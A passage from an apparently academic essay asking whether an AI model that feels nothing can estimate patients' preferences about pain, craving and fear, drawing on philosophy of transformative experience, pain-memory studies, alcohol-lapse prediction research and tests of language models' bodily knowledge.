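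Cath's solution is that people can learn true answers to the question "What is it like?" from testimony, but without knowing those answers in the way that experience allows. Something similar happens with knowing how to do things. If someone points at a cyclist and truthfully tells Mary, "That is a way for you to ride a bike," she knows a correct answer to the question of how to ride one, but she may still be unable to ride. In another of Cath's cases, Mary scans the brain of somebody who is looking at something red, points to the resulting brain state and correctly says that this is how it feels to see red. She has a true answer, but few people would say that she knows what seeing red is like.

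Cath distinguishes three grades of knowledge of what an experience is like. Gold-standard knowledge of war comes from attending to one's own experiences of war. Silver-standard knowledge draws on one's own experience of something similar. For example, an ambulance officer who has dealt with shocked, injured and sometimes violent people can read Marlantes on war and recognise that parts of it must feel like certain moments at work. Bronze-standard knowledge comes from sources such as books and interviews, without any support from one's own feelings. Within each grade, a person can know more or less. Someone who has studied only the guilt and shame that soldiers feel knows less about war than someone who has also learned about the comradeship and elation.

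This lets Cath accuse Paul of using "know what it is like" in two senses. Only parents know what parenthood is like, if knowing means having gold-standard knowledge. But the claim that people need to know what parenthood is like to estimate its value is plausible only if knowing means having a weaker kind of knowledge, which people without children can have. No single sense makes both claims plausible, so Paul's conclusion doesn't follow.

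Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, supports this charge with an argument about memory. Suppose Stephanie has often been on holiday to Skye and is deciding whether to go again. Paul agrees that she can decide rationally by imagining another trip. But an imagined holiday shares only some of the qualities of a real one, just as picturing a friend's face differs from seeing it. If Stephanie's imperfect model is good enough to judge by, an imperfect model that someone builds from similar experiences could be too. The comparison is stronger for pain because, given the hot-cold empathy gap, a calm person who remembers being in pain often has a poor model of it.

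Cath accepts that this argument has limits. A blind saxophonist deciding whether to have surgery that would give him sight has no experiences close enough to seeing to build on. In a later book, Cath adds that some simple sensations, such as seeing red, may share no parts with anything else. But complex experiences, like going to war or being a parent, involve much that is already familiar.

An assistant that feels nothing is worse off than any of these people. It has no similar experiences, so it can have only bronze-standard knowledge. Cath's argument about imperfect models doesn't help it, because those models are made of imagined feelings. It can still have a great deal of bronze-standard knowledge. Nancy Sherman, a philosopher who has never been to war, has interviewed hundreds of veterans, and Cath thinks it reasonable to say that she knows what war is like better than most other people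 who have not fought. Sherman has presumably felt fear and guilt herself, so her knowledge isn't purely second-hand. But an assistant with thousands of accounts of knee surgery would know many true things about how it feels, including some that a patient who had the operation once would not.

Those accounts may leave out some of what patients learn. The Templeton Foundation's *Pregnant Pause* describes a philosopher who had been pregnant and found it difficult to explain her new understanding to people who had not. It may be easier to convey how good or bad an experience was than what it was like, since Mary could learn that the closet was wonderful without any description of it. Knowing how good or bad an experience was is also more useful for estimating what Ana wants.

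### What an AI without feelings can still use

An AI that feels nothing can still use testimony and observation, since neither requires the estimator to have had the experience in question. Mary has never been in the closet, but she has enjoyed and disliked many other things, so she knows roughly what people mean when they say they greatly valued something. An AI without feelings has never valued anything in that way, a complication Dougherty and colleagues had no reason to discuss. Its whole understanding of the scale has to come from how people use it.

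Comparisons between experiences may be enough to estimate preferences. People compare experiences with one another, and they show how much one matters by what they will give up to get or avoid it. An assistant can learn that most people would rather have a toothache than a kidney stone, or how much money they want for another minute in ice water, and use these comparisons to judge a new report. But it has no independent way to check how bad the experiences are. A person who hears "the worst pain of my life" can compare it with pains of their own, while the assistant can compare it only with other reports and with what people did. If everybody exaggerated in the same way and their choices did not show it, the assistant could not find out. People might notice, though their memories of pain are unreliable too.

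The assistant can't reason from similar experiences of its own. But the Vegemite example works because Mary's reaction to anchovies predicts her own reaction to Vegemite. Likewise, Ana's past reactions are the most relevant to what she wants. The assistant can ask how she coped with a broken wrist, or whether an earlier painkiller made her feel unpleasantly foggy. It can also learn which pains are alike from patients who have had more than one kind. A nurse can do all this too and draw on her own experience, but her reactions may mislead her about Ana's.

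Villiger describes a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli in which people predicted their feelings about radically new outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones, though Cath points out that both kinds of prediction were inaccurate. This suggests that personal experience helps such predictions less than Paul supposes. Experience still has some use, since feeling the ice water made people more cautious. But where thousands of people have been through a state and said what it was worth to them, an estimator probably loses little by not having felt it.

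Not knowing what a state feels like matters more when the state is rare or new. Suppose only five people have ever had a new drug's unpleasant side effect. With almost no testimony to rely on, a doctor might try to imagine the effect from its parts, such as a kind of nausea combined with a kind of dread. Silver-standard knowledge could help here. It helps less with common states, because testimony is plentiful, and with states unlike anything the doctor has felt, because imagination has nothing to build on.

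Familiar experiences may combine in unexpected ways. Cath has often eaten kiwifruit and often walked down Sydney Road in Melbourne, and is confident of knowing roughly what doing both at once would be like, but not what it would be like on a psychedelic drug. Pain with panic and three nights without sleep may be more like the psychedelic case than it seems. An assistant that had read many separate accounts of pain, panic and sleeplessness might not know how they combine, and a doctor who had felt each separately might be confident but wrong. With so few cases, both would do better to ask the five patients, or Ana herself if she is the sixth.

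An estimator has only behaviour to go on with people who cannot report at all, such as newborn babies and some people with advanced dementia. This may be harder than Sparky's case suggests, because human observers may be relying on more than what they see. Someone who watches a dog leap about may take it to be happy partly because they know how they feel when they do something similar. If so, a being without feelings could not use observation in quite the same way. The assistant would have to learn what a grimace usually means from people who grimaced and could also say how they felt, then assume that the connection holds for people who cannot speak.

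That assumption can fail. Pribram's patient could at least say that she was not hungry, whereas a baby or someone with advanced dementia could not correct the observer. A human observer has to assume much the same thing, but can also draw on their own experience. That may help when the patient's body works much like the observer's, but it could mislead when illness has changed how the patient expresses pain. For a patient who has never been able to speak, and whose condition few others share, neither a person nor an AI has a good basis for a confident estimate, and the AI's is probably weaker.

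### Does understanding suffering require empathy?

Some people would accept all this and still say that the assistant does not understand Ana's suffering, and on one account of empathy they would be right. Cath describes an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton in which Emily imagines being in a cave that Oscar is exploring, begins to panic, and judges that Oscar is panicking too. For Walton, Emily empathises only when she uses her own panic as a sample of his and thinks, "Oscar feels like this." An AI that feels nothing has no sample to use, so it cannot empathise in Walton's sense.

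Paul has argued that nobody can explain empathy without appealing to the first-person point of view. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Empathy and transformative experience without the first person point of view*, reply that they can. If they are right, an AI doesn't need a first-person point of view to empathise. On Walton's account, however, the empathiser must also feel something, so an AI that feels nothing still could not empathise.

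For estimating preferences, though, the question is whether a lack of empathy leads to errors. Emily's panic gives her an idea of how Oscar feels, but that idea is accurate only to the extent that the two are alike. If Oscar is an experienced caver who is enjoying himself, Emily's empathy will mislead her, while someone who had asked him would know better. Cath gives a similar example, in which Marama, who likes caving, may fail to realise how it feels to Bill, who has claustrophobia.

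A more serious version of the objection is that an estimator that feels nothing can know the facts and miss their importance. Villiger quotes the philosopher David Sobel, who wrote in 1994 that people can be vividly aware of the facts of a case yet "dead to the import" of them until they have had the experience. A healthy doctor may know that a treatment causes constant nausea, mention it as one item on a list, and discover only as a patient that it ruins every day. An assistant that had learned only what the side effects were could make the same mistake. But former patients can report that the nausea ruined every day, and many stop the treatment because of it. An estimator that gives those reports proper weight can judge the importance correctly without being moved by it. Still, descriptions of symptoms are much easier to find than patients' judgments of how much the symptoms matter, so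 an estimator may know the side effects without knowing how much weight to give them.

People in pain may also want company. Cath notes that parents and veterans form groups partly because they find comfort in being with people who have had similar experiences. An assistant that feels nothing cannot offer Ana that kind of company. If she wants to talk to someone who has had similar pain, a correct estimate of her preferences would include that wish, and the assistant could help her find someone.

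### Who has the standing to judge?

Another objection is that only people who have been through a state are entitled to say what it is worth. Paul suggests trying to tell a Vietnam veteran that you know what fighting there was like because you have seen a graphic film about it. The veteran would rightly object, and Paul expects you would also sense that you were missing something. Cath describes a 2017 event where an Australian charity that raises money for homeless people had chief executives put on virtual reality headsets to get a glimpse of homelessness. Critics on Twitter called it "tone deaf" and "dystopian".

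It isn't arrogant to try to learn part of what homelessness or war is like, though Cath agrees that it is arrogant to think a headset or a book can give someone the experience. Cath even thinks that people sometimes have a duty to try. Someone whose partner lives with a disability, for example, ought to find out what that is like for their partner, even though they will learn only part of it. The standing objection is strongest against an assistant that says "I know exactly how you feel", which would be false if the assistant feels nothing. An assistant doesn't claim this when it openly bases its estimate on what other patients have said.

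Paul's advice points the same way. Because people cannot fully imagine experiences very different from their own, Paul thinks they should give more credence to those who have had them than their own imagination would suggest. That means relying on testimony, as an assistant without feelings has to do anyway. There is also evidence that imagination is unreliable here. Villiger cites work by Carel and colleagues, who report that people with serious conditions, including paraplegia, kidney failure and cancer, consistently rate their own wellbeing higher than healthy people do when imagining themselves with those conditions. An estimator that had asked the patients would come closer to their view than a healthy person relying on imagination, though someone who has adapted to an illness may also have changed what they care about, as in Paul's lobotomy example.

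If only people who had felt a state could judge how much it matters to someone else, most of the people who now make these judgements would be excluded too. Most surgeons have never had the operations they perform, and a daughter who speaks for her unconscious father has usually not had his illness. Having been through something also doesn't guarantee good judgement about other people, as Hodges and colleagues found with new mothers.

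The objection is right that Ana's word about how bad her pain is should normally count for more than anyone else's estimate, because only she feels it. This applies to a nurse's estimate too, but a nurse may be tempted to think Ana is making a fuss because her own operation was not so bad. An assistant has no such memory, but it could make the same mistake by treating Ana as an outlier because most patients reported less pain. An average is a reasonable guide when a patient cannot speak, but it is not a good reason to doubt one who has just said how she feels.

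## What do reports made during pain, craving or fear add to later descriptions?

Former patients can tell an assistant what relief was worth to them only if they remember their pain well enough to judge it. Psychologists have tested such memories by having people rate pain while it lasts and comparing the ratings with what the same people say afterwards. The later accounts differ from the ratings in fairly regular ways, so an assistant that learned only from people who had recovered would also learn the errors in their memories. Reports made during pain, craving or fear avoid some of those errors, but they have gaps too, and researchers usually ask people how they feel, not what they want.

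### What people remember about pain

For *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman and colleagues had 32 volunteers hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The volunteers also held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which most people still find painful. The longer trial included as much pain as the shorter one, plus more, but 22 volunteers chose the longer one when they had to repeat one of the two.

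The usual explanation is the peak-end rule. According to *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, an ethical analysis from 2025, people judge a past experience by its most intense moment and how it ended, not by how long it lasted or how bad it was on average. If so, the volunteers preferred the longer version because its ending was slightly milder.

Redelmeier and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in hospital patients in 1996. In their study, 154 people having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera) and 133 people having stones broken up rated their pain every minute, then judged the total pain an hour after the procedure. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 67 minutes, but duration did not predict the patients' judgements. The judgements correlated at about 0.6 with the worst pain and about 0.4 with the pain at the end (0 means no relationship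 and 1 a perfect one). Asking people soon afterwards therefore doesn't avoid the problem. The colonoscopy patients' judgements six months later still correlated at 0.77 with the ones they gave after an hour.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to improve patients' memories. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Every 60 seconds, patients rated their pain by moving a marker on a screen between "no pain" and "extreme pain". Once the sedatives had worn off, they marked their total discomfort on a 10-centimetre line.

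The worst pain was almost the same in both groups (8.0 and 8.1 out of 10), but the final minutes were milder for patients who had the extra time (1.7 against 2.5). Those patients remembered less discomfort (4.4 against 4.9), and fewer of them ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, such as a visit to the dentist or two days in bed with flu (8.3% against 14.0%). These differences are modest. The procedure lasted only about a minute longer on average, so the trial is stronger evidence for the effect of a gentler ending than for the claim that people overlook added pain.

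The same data count against the strong form of the rule, in which people remember only the worst and final moments. The pain patients remembered correlated best with their average pain (0.56), followed by the worst moment (0.44), the last three minutes (0.33) and the duration (0.10). The average may lead partly because it covers about 27 ratings, including the worst and final ones, and evens out errors in single ratings. Still, people who remembered only two moments would not be expected to produce this result. Two other studies also complicate the rule. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, average, worst and final discomfort during a demanding mental task each helped to explain what people remembered. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, 47 people did an exercise test that ended with two easier minutes. Their worst breathlessness explained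 43% of the variation in what they recalled, and adding the final level explained no more.

The worst moment matters in all of these studies, the ending matters in some, and duration hardly matters in the colonoscopy studies. But none of the experiences lasted much more than an hour, while pain after a knee replacement lasts for days. Redelmeier and colleagues think duration may matter more when longer experiences are also more intense, as in labour. If people neglect duration after surgery too, a patient who had four terrible nights might describe the pain much as a patient who had one would. An assistant that relied on those descriptions would undervalue any treatment that shortens pain without lowering its peak.

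Later descriptions can help predict later choices even when they are wrong about the past. About half of the patients in the 2003 trial had another colonoscopy in the following years. Their pain ratings during the procedure did not predict who would return, but their memories did. Among patients who ranked it the worst of the eight experiences, 45% came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad. Medical reasons for a repeat examination also mattered. Still, an assistant predicting whether Ana would agree to have her other knee replaced should probably ask what she remembers of the first operation, though it has to ask her during her second night to learn how bad that night is.

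### How experience sampling works

Minute-by-minute ratings are practical when a research assistant is beside the patient. For states that come and go over months, researchers use experience sampling, often by phone. Wyant, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, followed 151 people in Madison, Wisconsin, for up to three months. All had at least a moderate alcohol problem, had stopped drinking one to eight weeks earlier and wanted to stay abstinent.

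Their phones prompted them four times a day. The first and last prompts came near waking and bedtime, and the other two came at random times in each half of the day so that participants could not choose convenient moments to report. Each prompt had seven to ten questions. Participants first gave the times of any drinking they had not yet reported. They then rated their strongest craving and the most intense risky situation, stressful event and pleasant event since the last prompt, as well as how pleasant and how alert they felt right then. The first prompt of the day also had questions about what they expected, including how likely they were to drink in the coming week.

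Only the questions about current feelings concern the moment itself. The craving question is about peak craving over the past few hours, so the answer relies on memory, though over a much shorter time than in an interview three months later. People also seem to remember the peak best.

A single answer is hard to interpret because people use a scale differently. Suppose two people both rate their craving at 6, but one has averaged 2 so far and the other has averaged 6. The rating is a warning only for the first person, because it is well above their average. Wyant and colleagues therefore gave their model each person's lowest, highest, median and latest answers over periods from 12 hours to a week, and the difference between each of these and that person's average. Together with the day of the week and facts such as age and income, these made up 285 inputs.

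For every hour of the study, the researchers then calculated the model's inputs from what the person had reported up to that point. They marked whether the person started drinking during a 24-hour period that began immediately or one day, three days, one week or two weeks later. They then trained a learning algorithm to combine the inputs so that its forecasts matched the marked examples as closely as possible. There were about 274,000 examples for the next 24 hours, and 7.7% of them were lapses. Because these examples overlap heavily and all come from 151 people, they provide less information than the same number of independent examples would.

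To check whether the model generalized, Wyant and colleagues tested it on people whose answers they hadn't used to train it. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen period with a lapse than to a randomly chosen period without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### How well do the reports predict lapses?

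The model scored 0.91 for the next 24 hours and 0.85 for a day two weeks ahead. Wyant, Sant'Ana and colleagues had trained an earlier version on the same kind of reports, and it scored 0.93 for the next hour (*Machine learning models for temporally precise lapse prediction in alcohol use disorder*). These are high scores for predicting human behaviour, and even people who had felt every craving themselves would probably struggle to match them.

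However, past drinking was the most important input overall. The model scored only 0.78 to 0.79 when predicting a person's first lapse in the study, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for later lapses. Much of its predictive ability comes from the fact that people who drank recently tend to drink again. Craving contributed steadily, however far ahead the forecast was. On most individual days, stressful events affected the next-day forecast more than any other input, so the reports do add information that a list of past lapses would lack.

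A model can also rank days well and still give poor probabilities. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so 0 is perfect. Someone who ignored every report and always forecast the overall rate of 7.6% for a day two weeks ahead would score about 0.070 (0.076 × 0.924). The two-week model scored 0.077, slightly worse, until Wyant and colleagues adjusted its probabilities, which brought it to 0.063. The next-day model did much better, scoring 0.043 after adjustment, against about 0.071 for always forecasting the overall rate. An assistant could reasonably tell a user that tomorrow looks riskier than usual, but giving a precise percentage for a day two weeks away would overstate the forecast's accuracy.

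The next-day score was 0.04 lower for women than for men, and the two-week score was 0.10 lower. It was about 0.13 lower for participants who were not White or were Hispanic, though there were only 20 of them. General patterns learned mostly from one group may not apply to another.

Pulick, Curtin and Mintz (2025), in *Idiographic Lapse Prediction With State Space Modeling*, asked whether each person needs a separate model. They used 148 people from the same project, so their results are not independent confirmation of Wyant's, and only the morning report, which has nine questions apart from the one on past drinking. Their personal models assume that a hidden state of mind lies behind a person's answers and changes from day to day. For a single question the equations are:

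answer today = a × state today + c + noise

state tomorrow = b × state today + d + noise

The researchers estimate a, b, c and d separately for each person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people both answer 6 today, and that for both of them a is 1, c is 1 and d is 0. The hidden state is then 5 for both. If b is 0.8 for the first person and 0.4 for the second, the expected state tomorrow is 4 for the first and 2 for the second, and their expected answers are 5 and 3. The forecasts differ because the first person's cravings fade more slowly. The full version uses two hidden quantities to handle all nine questions and lapses together.

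A personal model has no lapses to learn from until the person has lapsed. Pulick and colleagues therefore started each model with values typical of the other participants and gradually adjusted them to fit the person's own data. They compared these models with two classifiers, each trained on data from many people, at predicting a lapse on the same day, within three days and within seven days.

With at least 30 days of a person's answers, the personal models did best on average in all three tasks, although the evidence was weak for same-day lapses at 45 days. With 15 days, the general classifiers did clearly better on the two longer tasks. Pulick and colleagues think this is because a personal model forecasts a week by simulating one day after another, so an early mistake grows.

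For someone managing an addiction or chronic pain over years, a personal model should therefore be worth waiting for. Ana will probably recover from her operation before anyone could fit one. On her second night the assistant has perhaps a dozen of her pain scores, so it would do better to use a general model of patients after knee surgery and compare tonight with her earlier scores to judge whether it is unusual for her.

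*A longitudinal observational study with ecological momentary assessment and deep learning* (Heinz, Price and colleagues, 2025) followed 62 adults taking buprenorphine, a substitute opioid, for addiction. Three times a day for 12 weeks, the participants answered prompts about topics that included craving, pain, stress, mood, withdrawal symptoms and where they were. The researchers trained a separate neural network on each topic to predict, from a week of answers, whether a person would take non-prescribed opioids a day later.

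Reports of drug use in the past hour predicted opioid use best, with a score of 0.97. Reports of mood scored 0.91, craving 0.82, stress 0.80 and pain 0.79. The craving model identified 74% of the occasions when people used opioids, but only one in five of its warnings was correct. Each network predicted later reports from the same people it had learned from, so it could learn who used opioids often. Wyant and colleagues tested their model on new people, so their scores are not comparable with these. The ranking of topics is also tentative because only 32 participants reported any non-prescribed use.

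Craving did worse than mood or the person's surroundings, which is surprising because craving comes closest to a report of wanting the drug. But people with strong cravings often hold out, and whether they do depends on where they are, who is with them and how they feel.

### Predicting people's ratings from their own words

Most people will not answer four questionnaires a day for an assistant, but they will type messages to it. In 2026, SemEval, a regular series of competitions between language-processing systems, tested how much such text reveals about the writer's feelings. Task 2 used essays and lists of feeling words that US service workers had written in answer to "How are you feeling?" Each writer had also rated how pleasant the feeling was (valence, from 0 to 4) and how activated they felt (arousal, from 0 to 2), and competitors had to predict these ratings. Most earlier research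 of this kind instead tested whether systems agreed with outsiders who read a text and judged the writer's emotion.

*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came first overall among 25 teams. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-5 rated texts as examples, asked it to choose an emotion label for each new text, and converted the labels into numbers. Their first trials produced ratings that were too strong, so they told the model to pick the weakest label that the text supported. The system's predictions correlated with people's own ratings at 0.667 for valence and 0.554 for arousal, compared with 0.557 and 0.299 for a simpler baseline from the organisers. Tee (2026), in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, combined a smaller language model with a dictionary of emotional words and averaged 0.547, compared with about 0.61 for the winner.

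A correlation of 0.667 leaves more than half of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. The better arousal result also came mostly from writers whose earlier ratings the model had seen. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes an AI companion that estimated people's feelings from their accounts of daily events. It matched the winner on valence, at 0.669, but reached only 0.236 on arousal. A system can often tell from text alone whether someone feels good or bad, but it is much less reliable at judging how worked up they are.

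The contest also included forecasting how each person's ratings would change from one entry to the next, and for this the text was nearly useless. Hryhoryeva and colleagues got their best results from a small model that used only a person's recent ratings and a learned profile of that person. It scored 0.675 for valence and 0.683 for arousal. The organisers' baseline scored 0.615 and 0.670 using only the previous rating, and adding the text lowered its scores to 0.430 and 0.405. Part of this success comes from the design of the task, since somebody at the top of a scale can only stay there or fall. Even so, Ana's last few ratings may be more useful than everything she has typed for predicting how she will feel in a few hours.

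Craving is harder to estimate from text than mood. *Systematic Evaluation of Auto-Encoding and Large Language Model Representations* (Singh, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 10,108 short texts that 120 US service workers wrote when their phones prompted them. The models' estimates correlated with the writers' ratings of pleasantness at up to 0.65, but with their ratings of alcohol craving at only about 0.21 to 0.32. The models were fairly small, and a stronger one might do better. But the prompt asked people how they were feeling and did not mention alcohol, so many of the texts may contain no sign of craving, and the simplest fix is to ask people about it directly.

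### When people do not answer, or answer differently

People may be least likely to answer prompts on their phones when they are craving badly or have just used drugs. In the study by Heinz and colleagues, participants left about 30% of the prompts unanswered. When the researchers trained the model, they counted a missing answer as drug use, a common precaution in addiction research, but gave those examples less weight. They excluded missing answers when they measured accuracy, so the scores don't show how well the model works when people don't reply.

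Payment and selection raise the published response rates above what an ordinary app could expect. Wyant and colleagues paid participants $25 for each month in which they missed fewer than 10% of prompts, and another $99 for finishing the study. Even so, 15 of the 169 enrolled participants left before the first monthly visit, and the researchers excluded two others for careless or very infrequent answers. Pulick and colleagues removed three more who answered fewer than a quarter of the morning prompts, and acknowledge that their results mainly describe people who comply.

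Repeated questions might also change the state they measure. Someone who has not thought about alcohol all afternoon may start to when a phone asks about craving, while someone else may notice a craving early enough to do something about it. The available evidence comes from a very different setting. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* describes an experiment by Fredrickson and Kahneman in which people watched pleasant or unpleasant film clips. Those who rated their feelings throughout gave much the same overall rating afterwards as those who did not. This suggests that rating feelings during a short film does not distort the memory of it, but three months of questions about alcohol could still affect how much people crave it.

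Comparing people with their own averages corrects for some differences in how they use a scale, such as when Ana rates a pain 4 that another patient would rate 7, as long as each is consistent. But the correction also removes real differences. If a patient's pain has stayed at 8 for a week, an 8 will look normal for that patient, and a model that tracks only changes may miss the problem. The correction also can't help with people who give the same answer every time, a problem that Hryhoryeva and colleagues noticed in the SemEval data. An assistant needs both the score and the change, and even these can't show for certain whether a steady 8 means severe pain or a habit of choosing high numbers.

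Patients who cannot answer questions are mostly missing from this research. Redelmeier and colleagues excluded people with major cognitive limitations, severe additional illness or no English. Wyant and colleagues excluded people with severe psychosis or paranoia, and required participants to read and write English. Sensors could replace some of the questions. In *Evaluating cellular communication sensing for lapse risk prediction during early recovery*, Wyant, Yu and Curtin (2026) used 144 people's phone communication data to predict lapses the next day. But they still needed participants to report their drinking four times a day to train the model, and a patient with advanced dementia cannot give such reports.

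### What people want in the moment

The prediction studies recorded feelings, surroundings and behaviour, and most tried to predict a lapse. None asked people what they would give up for a drink, a dose or an hour without pain. Wyant and colleagues define a lapse as any drinking by someone whose goal is to abstain. Their model predicts when people will act against what they said they wanted, so a high score cannot show what they want at that moment. A person at high risk may be longing for a drink or for someone to talk them out of it, and many are probably longing for both.

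This will matter more as developers connect such forecasts to AI systems. The study plan *Maximizing Engagement, Trust, and Clinical Benefit of AI-Generated Recovery Support Messages* describes a model that uses people's locations and daily reports to predict lapses over the next day, with a score above 0.90. The model is intended for use with support messages written by an AI. Its forecast can indicate that a message might be needed and which risk to mention, but not whether the person would welcome the message at that moment. The simplest way to find that out is to ask them.

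Researchers have measured what people want during a hot state mainly in the laboratory. In these studies, smokers who were craving a cigarette named a price for waiting five minutes, and heroin users chose between money and an extra dose. These measurements are much closer to what Ana's assistant has to estimate, but each person gave only one or a few. The cold-water volunteers of 1993 also made a real choice, but only after both experiences were over, when they already remembered the one with more pain more favourably. There is even less evidence about fear. Pulick and colleagues suggest using their method to predict panic attacks but have not tested this, and a forecast of panic would still not show what the person wanted while panicking.

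Researchers can put a choice into an ordinary prompt. A nurse or an assistant could ask Ana for her pain score and then ask whether she would take another dose now if it left her drowsy until noon. If she says yes with a score of 5 one evening and no with a score of 7 the next, the assistant would learn within two days that her score is a poor guide to what she wants. Choices are also hard to compare between people, because $5 or a lost morning is worth more to some than to others. A person in severe pain may also agree to almost anything. Asking Ana the next day whether she was glad she took the dose would add her view from outside the pain, while she still remembered the night fairly well.

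## How much about bodily feeling can a language model learn from text?

Suppose Ana types that her knee feels "like a hot wire". Her assistant has to estimate how bad the pain is using only what it learned from other people's writing. The SemEval systems could often tell from text whether the writer felt good or bad, but those writers were describing their general mood. Pain, hunger and nausea are bodily states, and a model that has only read about bodies may have learned less about them.

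### Why text might teach it, and why it might not

A language model learns by predicting which words come next in large amounts of text, and people write about bodily feelings in fairly regular ways. Someone with a migraine tends to mention throbbing, a dark room and cancelled plans, while someone who has stubbed a toe may mention swearing and then laughing about it. A model trained on many such accounts can rank the migraine as worse without having felt either.

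*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) notes that people can also acquire new concepts from language alone, for example from the patterns in which words occur together. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research on people blind from birth, who can learn something about shape, texture and size from descriptions and inference but had trouble sorting animals by colour. This fits Cath's view that testimony can teach part of what an experience is like. Unlike a model that learns only from text, though, blind people can still touch and hear.

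Written accounts probably have gaps, too. People in severe pain rarely write about it at the time, so most accounts probably come from people who have recovered and whose memories have changed in the ways the colonoscopy studies found. Some sensations, especially tastes and smells, are hard to put into words. Writers also leave out what every reader already knows, such as how much effort it takes to stand on a sore leg.

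Word patterns can also mislead. "Hungry" and "full" are opposites but appear in similar sentences, so a system that relied on context alone might treat them as near-synonyms. Yang and colleagues tested whether models represent a word as closer to its synonym than to its opposite. They used 349 groups of three adjectives, such as "small", "little" and "big", including some about sensations inside the body such as hunger. Guessing would be right half the time, and the best model, an old text-only system called BERT, was right 72% of the time. The main results combine hunger with touch, taste, smell and hearing, so they don't show how well the models handled inner sensations.

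### How well do models rate words?

Most tests of bodily knowledge use ratings of single words. For the Lancaster Norms, a large English collection of these ratings, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience various concepts through actions of five body parts and through six senses, including interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body. Researchers give a model the same instructions and compare its ratings with people's.

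Even simple word statistics contain a good deal of this information. For *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026), Chen, Parti and colleagues had 291 Mandarin speakers rate 3,000 words on the same 11 scales. They then represented 2,859 of the words as lists of numbers, computed from the words that appear nearby in Chinese web pages and news. They trained a simple regression on nine-tenths of the words to predict ratings from these numbers, used it to predict the ratings of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every word had a prediction. They used no large language model, partly because its training data might have included published ratings.

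The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. The new ratings correlated about equally well with those from an earlier Chinese study, though that study covered only 664 nouns, so the comparison is rough. Taste and smell are hard to predict partly because more than 80% of the words scored below 1 out of 5 on them, so most of the ratings differ little. The result shows that text contains information about the body, but not that a system could extract it without help, because the regression needed thousands of human ratings to learn from.

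Language models get no such help when researchers simply ask them for ratings. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini on about 4,442 words. They asked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on qualities such as pleasantness and excitement, they found no evidence that the models did worse. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models did poorly on movement because people seldom describe movements, or because knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

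All six of those successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. On interoception, GPT-4 fell short of human agreement by only 0.11 standard deviations, while the other three models fell short by 1.8 to 4.1. So the evidence that models learn little about inner sensations comes mostly from models weaker than GPT-4.

A later comparison supports this. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 3,611 words. GPT-4o's interoception ratings correlated with people's at 0.725, about the same as the 0.707 correlation between two groups of ten people. The two smaller models reached 0.549.

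A high correlation means that a model ranks words in roughly the right order, but its ratings can still be too high or too low. People's interoception ratings averaged 1.07 out of 5, while GPT-4o's averaged 1.92. Models rated words such as "burden" and "poem" much higher than people did, apparently because these words are associated with emotion. But they rated "leukemia", "psychosis" and "rabies" lower than people did. Lee and colleagues suspect that people think of the pain and fear these diseases cause, while the models stay closer to the definitions.

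That mistake would matter to a patient, because an assistant that treats an illness as a definition could underestimate what it is like to have it. The right rating is harder to determine, because most of the people who rated "leukemia" had presumably never had it and were probably calm when they filled in the questionnaire. A model that matched their ratings perfectly would have learned what healthy people associate with the word.

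### Knowledge that models have but do not use

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) covers the newest models in this research. It tested 21, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the researchers asked the models for four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, as an earlier study had done with people. The researchers then sorted the answers into categories such as social life, inner states and emotions, and mere word associations. The models' answers included far fewer inner states and emotions than people's did, and far more word associations.

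The best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The nouns came from a German study and the models saw English translations, which might have widened the gap, but a second experiment with different words, half of them emotion words, gave a similar result (0.33 against 0.91). Bigger models did no better, and the models' answers were more like one another's than like people's.

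When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including emotion, touch and taste, the best reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. On this task, bigger models did better. So the models have much of the relevant knowledge and can produce it when asked, but they mention it unprompted less often than people do. Ana's assistant could therefore make the healthy doctor's mistake of listing nausea as just one side effect, even though it could tell her how much nausea matters if she asked.

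Yang and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. The best of the 30 models they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% correctly, compared with 86% for people. The 1,400 questions cover only sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can reason about hunger or pain. Models did worst on vision, especially on questions that required mentally rotating a shape or a body.

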